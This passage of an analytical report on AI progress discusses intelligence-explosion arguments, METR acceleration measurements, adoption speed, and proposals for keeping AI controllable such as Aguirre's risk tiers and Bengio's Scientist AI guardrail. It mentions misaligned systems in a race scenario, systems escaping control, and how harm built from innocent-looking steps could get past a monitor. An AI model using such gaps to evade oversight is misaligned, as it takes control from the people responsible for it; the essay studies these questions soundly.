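| *r* = 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 months | Progress keeps accelerating |

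If *r* stayed at 2, the doublings would speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. Physical limits would stop the doublings well before that, but might still allow a very large jump. Progress could also plateau even with fully automated research, if *r* is low enough.

Nobody knows the value of *r* for frontier AI. The DeepMind paper uses ordinary software research as the closest proxy with reasonable data and concludes that returns may be high enough for growth to accelerate, though the evidence is inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly judges from preliminary evidence that a software-driven explosion is possible. It focuses on software because developers can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas factories need time to produce better chips.

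The model also assumes that AI takes over every part of the research. If AI only writes code, other work soon becomes the bottleneck. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed how a large increase in coding output could produce a much smaller increase in research progress. One response to his analysis gives the extreme case, in which code is free and instant. If half of researchers' time goes on work that code cannot replace, progress can still at most double. Here Amdahl's law, which Branwen used against tools, is an argument against an explosion. Experiments are another possible bottleneck, because a million AI researchers would still have to share the available chips.

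### Signs of acceleration

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in minutes, or may fail at it.

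According to the Government Office for Science, the leading models' horizon on software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The 12-hour figure, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. But even 5.3 hours would be an 80-fold increase.

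The pace had already picked up before then. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the historical doubling time at about 210 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

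The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate of a horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

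*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder than short ones. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but not the later rise from about 5 hours to about 12, which is outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

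The METR graph covers mostly software tasks and uses a 50% success rate, which would be too low for a human worker to keep the job. The bigger mistake is therefore to read it as a forecast for every job. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople post the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining benchmark results, computing, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

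The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analytical choices, and falls to 1.4 if models from all developers are included. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

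*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of how strong that evidence was.

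A small experiment also found gains from a newer model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than asking researchers whether they feel more productive. But the pilot tested only one task with an easily measured result, and making a program faster is only a small part of research.

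The most striking evidence against a general halt comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and was also made with AI. Generations of excellent mathematicians had tried and failed to solve both problems.

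But a computer can check a proof line by line. The results show that AI has not stopped improving, though they don't show whether it improves only at tasks that can be checked this way.

### Work that is hard to grade

METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a proponent of gradual change, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that understanding the gap would take much more work. Newsroom America summarises the open question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

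The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. They argue that ordinary benchmarks overstate practical ability because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the tests.

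Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the key findings in their own results. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious defect in a system meant to improve itself.

Yet the scores do not look like a plateau. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best public model rose from about 65 to about 82 per cent in one version, on work that a computer could not grade. The flat result for OpenAI's model shows that a higher benchmark score does not always bring better work.

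AI agents have also improved at freelance projects, though from a lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges assess whether the work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began, and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. Better software around the models accounts for some of the increase. An agent that fails about five projects out of six cannot replace a freelancer, but a sixfold rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that only checkable abilities improve.

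The gap between a model's scores in different fields can attract attention even when it is small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored 170 for mathematics on Epoch's index and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Computers can check answers in both fields, so different training choices can make a model uneven without any deeper barrier.

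### Right once or right every time

Reliability needs its own test, because a model that solves a problem once in four attempts may look capable and still be useless for running a payroll. Kelly and colleagues' exam has 544 questions in 136 groups. One question is how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. At least three of four people had solved the original question in each group. The researchers also deliberately looked for weak spots by selecting questions that at least one of the models they used for calibration had already answered incorrectly.

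The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. But mastering a group required 16 correct answers out of 16, and on average these five mastered only 85.8 per cent of groups. This rule magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole groups.

People answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is worse than the leading models. Someone with that chance of success on each of 16 independent questions would get all 16 right only about 21 per cent of the time. This shows that 85.8 per cent is a better result than it sounds, but not that models are more reliable than people, because real people's mistakes are not independent and nobody gave them the full 16-answer test.

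People and models tended to get different questions wrong. People did best on pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic, while models did the reverse. Models did no better on questions that all four people solved than on questions that one person missed. A supervisor therefore cannot rely on common sense to guess which parts of a model's work need checking.

Reliability is also improving. Claude Fable 5.1 mastered 49.7 per cent of the groups and Fable 5.2 mastered 73.7 per cent. GPT-6 Astra mastered 83.4 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 92.4 per cent. Models are also getting faster at some everyday work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a computer-use test, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. These results don't prove that the remaining errors will disappear, and the last few per cent may be the hardest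 to eliminate. But anyone who expects unreliability to keep people in charge is assuming that the recent trend won't continue.

### Forecasts

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for 8-hour time horizons by August 2025, but progress that year was slower. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

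The METR assessment pushed many forecasts earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), interprets the assessment similarly but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

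These forecasts are less independent than they look, because they rely heavily on the same estimate from the same company. They also extend a trend in well-specified tasks to work that requires judgement, where AI is weaker. The naive extrapolation depends on returns to research staying high, which nobody has measured. In an earlier survey cited in the DeepMind paper, the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching a high, roughly human level.

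Anthropic takes acceleration seriously enough to include a threshold for it in its safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

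### Britain's scenarios for 2030

Governments have to plan without knowing which forecast is right. In June 2026 Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, built from different combinations of six uncertainties, including capability, security and the effect on jobs. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can use them to test policies.

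| Scenario | AI ability in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Progress slows, few organisations adopt AI deeply, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Progress slows, but widely available AI still displaces many workers and causes harms that are hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, new jobs appear and the economy booms |
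| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | AI pushes people out of most tasks, and much of the profit goes abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Growth is substantial, but developers neglect safety in a race and misaligned systems pose severe risks |

Even Slow Burn assumes systems more capable than those of 2026. The office expects AI to become more autonomous and to handle a wider range of professional work by 2030 in any case. Even if the underlying models improve much more slowly, companies can still get more out of them by building better products around them. Where progress slows in these scenarios, AI still improves, so Britain would have to deal with more powerful AI in all five.

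The office excluded estimates of likelihood from the study, so its two slowdown scenarios do not imply a 40 per cent chance of a slowdown. As in the Centre for Future Generations' two plateau scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same level of AI capability, but the first world is fairly calm and the second is disrupted, largely because of who has access to the models and how widely people use them.

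## Could slow adoption keep AI's effects gradual?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think slow adoption could keep AI's effects gradual. They argue that AI affects the world only when people use it, and that people are slow to change their habits, companies and laws. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, "normal" includes even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to redefine work about as thoroughly as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades and with people in control throughout.

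Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress levelling off. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and they think AI's effects would be gradual even if researchers could speed up their methods without limit. Interest in their essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, and their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published a guide for readers who had misunderstood this point. They explained that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view. The mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute it.

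### Why each stage takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on diffusion theory, the study of how new technologies spread. They call the discovery of new methods "invention", the development of products "innovation" and the spread of those products through society "diffusion". In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and illustrates all four stages with software:

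| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | AI code editors | Trials of whether professionals work better with the product | Capable models are still unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
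| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Companies, laws and social norms have to change |

Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, because losing a practice game harms nobody, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development. Cotra and Narayanan debate this point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* As Cotra puts the argument, developers have to wait for a system to fail in real conditions before it can learn from the failures, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

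Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because simple models are easier to check. Regulators can also impose limits after something goes wrong. Automated trading seems to have contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers that halt trading.

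### Electric factories

Adaptation is the slowest stage, and the paper's main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam boiler with an electric generator, left everything else in place and gained very little.

The gains came once owners realised that electricity could carry power wherever they needed it, which let them arrange the factory around the assembly line. This required new buildings, new ways of hiring and training workers, and new labour laws. The economic historian Paul David found that the benefits showed up in productivity statistics only about 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, according to research by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts cited by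 the IMF (2025).

In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, July 2026), Narayanan compares AI agents that companies sell as "drop-in replacements" for workers to the electric generators. A firm that gives an agent a clerk's old duties and changes nothing else repeats the factory owners' mistake. He thinks adaptation to AI will take decades and has not really started, even in software engineering.

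### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about superintelligence should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so better AI makes people more powerful as well. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI working alone with people who use AI, though whether those people would still contribute anything is a separate question.

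The distinction between capability and power also changes what safety requires. In the usual story, AI becomes more capable, gains power as a result, and people lose control. Alignment researchers therefore try to ensure that a powerful AI would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from gaining much power, using methods engineers already know. A company can give each system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and shut it down automatically if it crosses a limit. For example, an AI accountant might be brilliant at finding tax savings but unable to make a payment without a manager's approval.

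Narayanan still defended the distinction in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show. The weakness of the distinction is that it depends on people continuing to withhold access from agents, even though wide access is much of what makes an agent useful. Competition may push people to grant that access.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. In one study they discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others could give up a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the first group had nothing at stake and that people often give to charity willingly. These objections are fair, but they make the prediction depend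 heavily on what counts as acting against one's interests.

### From doing the work to supervising it

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if AI does more of the work, people will spend more of their time telling it what to do and checking the results. Something similar happened in factories, where many workers now monitor machines that do what people once did by hand. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (June 2026), they compare the future software engineer to a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but remains in control.

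They describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, then test it, maintain it and take responsibility for it. AI has taken over much of the middle layer. They think the outer layers will resist automation however capable AI becomes, because somebody has to choose between competing needs and answer for the result. This is partly a prediction about institutions, since they argue that even if AI could do the outer layers well, societies could still insist on a responsible human.

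The employment figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite are consistent with gradual change. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of American software engineers was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 per cent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 per cent had made them because of AI already in use. Narayanan and Kapoor take the gap as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. It also means that people can lose their jobs because of AI before their employer adopts it, which weakens the idea that slow adoption protects them.

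### What the adoption figures measure

The essay's evidence on adoption dates from August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The 40 per cent includes anyone who used it at all. The essay puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is the closest of the three figures to a measure of economic impact.

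Surveys of a single profession can mislead in the same way. The American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but according to the authors' guide, this includes transcribing dictated notes. In 2024 only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before.

Layoff notices measure a later stage. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. By late May 2026, only one company, Nespresso, had ticked it. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that Nespresso's notice covered 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers.

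The notices rely on companies to report their own reasons honestly. They also miss cuts in hiring, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider the main way AI reduces employment.

These figures fit the slow-adoption view, in which many people try AI, fewer rely on it and economic effects lag behind. But the figures on use date from 2024, and they would probably look similar in the early years of a much faster transition. ChatGPT was only four years old in November 2026, and factory owners took decades to learn how to use electricity. The figures are evidence that AI has not already caused a sudden transformation, but they are much weaker evidence about the next five years.

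### Driverless cars and AI prescriptions

Driverless cars show how outside limits can hold back a technology that is already on the road. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company stopped its driverless service nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

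Narayanan and Kapoor think losing its licence was a big reason Cruise fell behind Waymo, a more cautious rival with a better safety record. They compare four driverless-car developers and conclude that safety helped decide which succeeded. Four companies are a small sample, though, and safety constraints that mainly hold back careless companies will not slow a careful one much.

Utah's experiment with AI prescribing suggests that legal limits can also loosen quickly. In a state-approved pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines without a doctor's visit. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the AI can issue them by itself.

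The pilot tests whether a regulator will let AI make a limited medical decision, and under what supervision. It does not yet show how well the AI prescribes. The doctor moves from treating patients to supervising the AI, as the essay predicts, but soon has much less to supervise. At 50 renewals a week, a class of medicine would need full review for only five weeks. Renewals are an easy place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug, and Utah could demand far more evidence for new prescriptions. Still, regulators who reduce supervision in stages as a system proves reliable may need months, rather than the decades that the history of electricity would suggest.

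### A hospital and an AI laboratory

The speed of adoption depends heavily on who is adopting. Suppose a hospital buys a system to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital has to connect the system to its records, check that it works on the hospital's own patients, decide who responds to alarms at night, and train the staff. It may also need to satisfy regulators and insurers.

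These checks matter because a tool can do well in its developer's tests and still fail in use. A sepsis tool from the medical-records company Epic looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly copying diagnoses that doctors had already made, which doesn't help a doctor who has yet to make one. A more capable model trained on the same records could have made the same mistake.

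When an AI laboratory finishes a better coding agent, its engineers can start using it that afternoon. They already know how such agents fail, automatic tests catch many errors within minutes, and a bad change is usually easy to undo. No patient is at risk, and the laboratory doesn't need anyone's permission. Unlike a hospital with a better sepsis alarm, the laboratory can also use its new tool to help build the next one.

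Even a laboratory cannot speed up all of its work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more releases. If eight times as much code means that coding took an eighth of the time, Amdahl's law implies that coding had been about 26 per cent of the work. Making coding instant would then raise the gain only from 30 to about 36 per cent. The gain could be larger if AI also sped up deciding what to build and checking the results.

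### Objections and replies

Software can spread much faster than electric motors did. A company that reorganises around AI needs new procedures but seldom needs a new building. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Giving people access to a tool does not mean they will use it, or use it well. They note in their guide that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Their argument is a good reason to expect adoption to lag behind capability, but the precedent of electricity only weakly supports a lag of several decades, because some of that delay came from rebuilding factories.

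AI might also help with its own adoption. An agent could write the software that connects a new system to a hospital's records, or interview experienced staff and write down what they know. The authors answer that many obstacles lie outside the technology, so better design cannot remove them. Clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years, and air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. This argument is convincing for trials and for institutions that cannot agree on reform, but less so for connecting systems and recording unwritten knowledge. Those two tasks are also on Narayanan's list of barriers, and agents may soon do both well.

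Reliability is another barrier on his list. In July, Narayanan reported that it had risen by only 5 or 10 percentage points in about two years, while capability had risen sharply. Later in the year, Kelly and colleagues found sharp gains between successive models, which is more encouraging for anyone who wants to automate.

AI laboratories are a harder case because they can adopt their own systems immediately, and METR already sees signs that AI is speeding up their research. Narayanan replies that even an AI that built its own successor would not suddenly put everyone out of work. Such an AI might make models faster and cheaper to run without making them more creative, and new drugs would still need trials.

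He and Kapoor also doubt that such an AI is close. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. This is early evidence from only two papers, but it matches the weakness in open-ended work that METR and Epoch AI found.

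Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident on this point than their original essay suggests. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, they acknowledge that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2026 Narayanan described the framework as correct "unless and until" something like that causes a break with the past. They are right to make this exception, because a laboratory could gain a dangerous lead by using its systems internally while hospitals and law firms were still working out how to use the previous version.

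A few uses of AI may matter more than the average. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts that AI's effects on jobs have been slow, but worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal who uses an AI agent to break into computers does not need to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator.

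Their case for safety from misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability, not on slow diffusion. They want governments to invest in resilience, which means spreading defences across society. They think restricting access to models would fail, because the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the leading models within months. But defences also take time to spread. A hospital that takes a year to adopt a diagnostic system may take just as long to replace its vulnerable software, which gives attackers time to exploit it.

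The original essay also leaves out military AI, because it involves classified systems and follows different dynamics. The essay therefore offers little reassurance to anyone whose main fear is that one state will use AI to overpower the others.

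## Could societies choose to build only controllable tools?

Societies could probably choose to build only controllable tools, at least for some years, because the most powerful AI systems depend on scarce chips that only a few companies can make. No government has made that choice yet. A company that held back alone would mostly lose customers to rivals selling agents, so the limit would have to apply to everyone.

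Four proposals from 2025 describe alternatives to superintelligence that would keep people in control. They differ on which systems are too dangerous to build and who would stop anyone from building them.

### Four proposals

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has the strictest plan. It argues that governments should ban superintelligence and allow fully autonomous, general, expert-level AI only if its developer can guarantee that it is safe. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The bylaws might tell the executives to do what the fern wants, but the fern could not follow what they were doing, or notice if they rewrote the bylaws. He would let people reconsider the ban once they understand AI much better and have debated it worldwide.

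Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply the reason. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and the computer-checked mathematics of 2026 makes it more plausible that AI could do the same for long ones. But somebody would still have to define "a human can shut it down" precisely enough for a computer to check, and that may be harder than the proof.

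Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues object to giving AI agency at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to fit the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. A drug company could ask how likely a molecule is to damage the liver, and the system would give a probability without having any goal that depended on whether the drug reached the market.

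Bengio and his colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail on agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and software would block the action if that chance was too high. This could work well for a single dangerous act, such as deleting a hospital's records. Harm is harder to catch when it results from a series of steps that each look innocent, such as renting a server, copying a file and opening an account. The guardrail would then have to judge the whole plan.

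Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, uses the word "superintelligence" for something closer to specialised AI. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that solve particular problems, mostly within one domain, and have limited autonomy. His best example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors solved at most about 20 per cent. The doctors had to work without colleagues or textbooks, so the real gap is probably smaller.

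MAI-DxO also shows that a specialised product need not run on a specialised model, because it is a layer of software that directs general-purpose language models. Suleyman's first example fits his description even less well, because it is an AI companion that would help everyone to learn, act and be productive, which is a very general task.

*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft will accept less than maximum capability to keep humans in control. *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025) describes the same announcement as an attempt to catch up in a crowded race. Both descriptions can be true, and a company that is behind has less to lose by recommending restraint.

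The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published a scenario called the Tool AI pathway, in which powerful systems with limited agency provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI by 2035. A companion scenario relies on decentralised defensive technology. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), a podcast with the head of Foresight's programme, presents the Tool AI pathway as the one that puts human oversight and democratic control first. Nearly all the experts Foresight interviewed preferred such a future in the near term, but mostly as a stage that would leave AGI available later.

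| Proposal | What it permits | What it forbids | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI pathway | Powerful systems with limited agency | Nothing, since it is a scenario | Nobody |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Narrow AI, passive general AI and general agents of limited ability | Superintelligence, and full AGI without a safety guarantee | Courts and national regulators, then an international agency |
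| Scientist AI | Non-agentic AI for research and for guarding agents | Nothing, though it urges developers away from agents | Developers and policymakers who find the argument convincing |
| Humanist superintelligence | Mostly domain-specific systems with limited autonomy | Unbounded, highly autonomous systems within Microsoft | Microsoft |

Only Aguirre's proposal includes a way to deal with a developer who disagrees with it.

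### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks the gravest danger comes from systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long or complex real-world tasks with little supervision. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope and can learn tasks that nobody trained it for, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the things it does best.

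A system that lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence leaves people some way to contain it. A self-driving car acts alone but can only drive. A brilliant adviser on every subject still needs someone to act on its advice, and a general assistant of modest ability will usually fail if it attempts something terrible. A system with all three properties can pursue a goal in any field without waiting for anyone, and it can replace the people who might have supervised it.

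| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Aguirre's risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor (AlphaFold) | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| Chatbot (GPT-4, from 2023) | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| Expert-level autonomous research agent | Strong | Strong | Strong | 3 |

A system's tier depends on how many of the strong properties it has, and determines what the developer must do. In tier 1, anyone may train the system, though regulators may ask for a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) before release. In tier 2, the developer must register the training run and pass independent audits before release. In tier 3, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training begins, and the finished system needs an off switch that nobody can remove. Any system that exceeds a limit on computing power falls in tier 4 and is prohibited.

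The chatbot's row is out of date. GPT-4 was not at expert level even in its best subjects, but the leading models of December 2026 clearly are, so a chatbot built on one of them belongs in at least tier 2.

The test is designed mainly for systems that might escape control, and it can understate the danger of misuse. An expert virology system that only answers questions would be narrow and passive, yet it could help someone start a pandemic. Aguirre recognises this and would move such a system to a higher tier.

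### How a chatbot becomes an agent

Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to pin down, because a programmer can add it in an afternoon:

1. A short program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line.
2. The model replies with text that names the next action.
3. The program carries out that action and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The program sends the conversation back to the model and repeats the cycle until the model replies that the job is done.

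At every step, the model only outputs what should happen next. The same model, with unchanged parameters, can be used as a passive adviser in one window and as an agent in another.

Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy includes systems that people can easily make autonomous. This closes a loophole, but it also puts a leading chatbot of 2026 in tier 3, even if its developer never lets it act. GPT-4 was not in tier 3 because it was too unreliable to be trusted with complex actions. As models improve, almost no systems may count as general and expert but passive. Aguirre also warns that pushing hard on any one of these three properties tends to raise the others.

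He suggests two technical remedies. Developers could train models to be poor at long-term planning, or build "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Both would make the model less useful, and users could get around the second by asking what an expert would do in their position.

Scientist AI has a similar weakness, since people can turn it into an agent. If it can predict the consequences of any action, a programmer can have it compare a hundred actions, then carry out the one most likely to achieve some goal, and repeat. The goal would come from the programmer, so a system built as Bengio and his colleagues intend should still have no goal of its own that would lead it to resist being switched off, which is a real gain in safety. But any rule that keeps AI passive has to cover how people use a model as well as how they train it.

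### Why developers might defect

Suleyman describes a collective action problem, in which less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. Suppose two rival developers can each build tools or agents. These made-up numbers show what one developer gains in each case:

| | Rival builds tools | Rival builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer builds tools** | 10 | 2 |
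| **Developer builds agents** | 15 | 4 |

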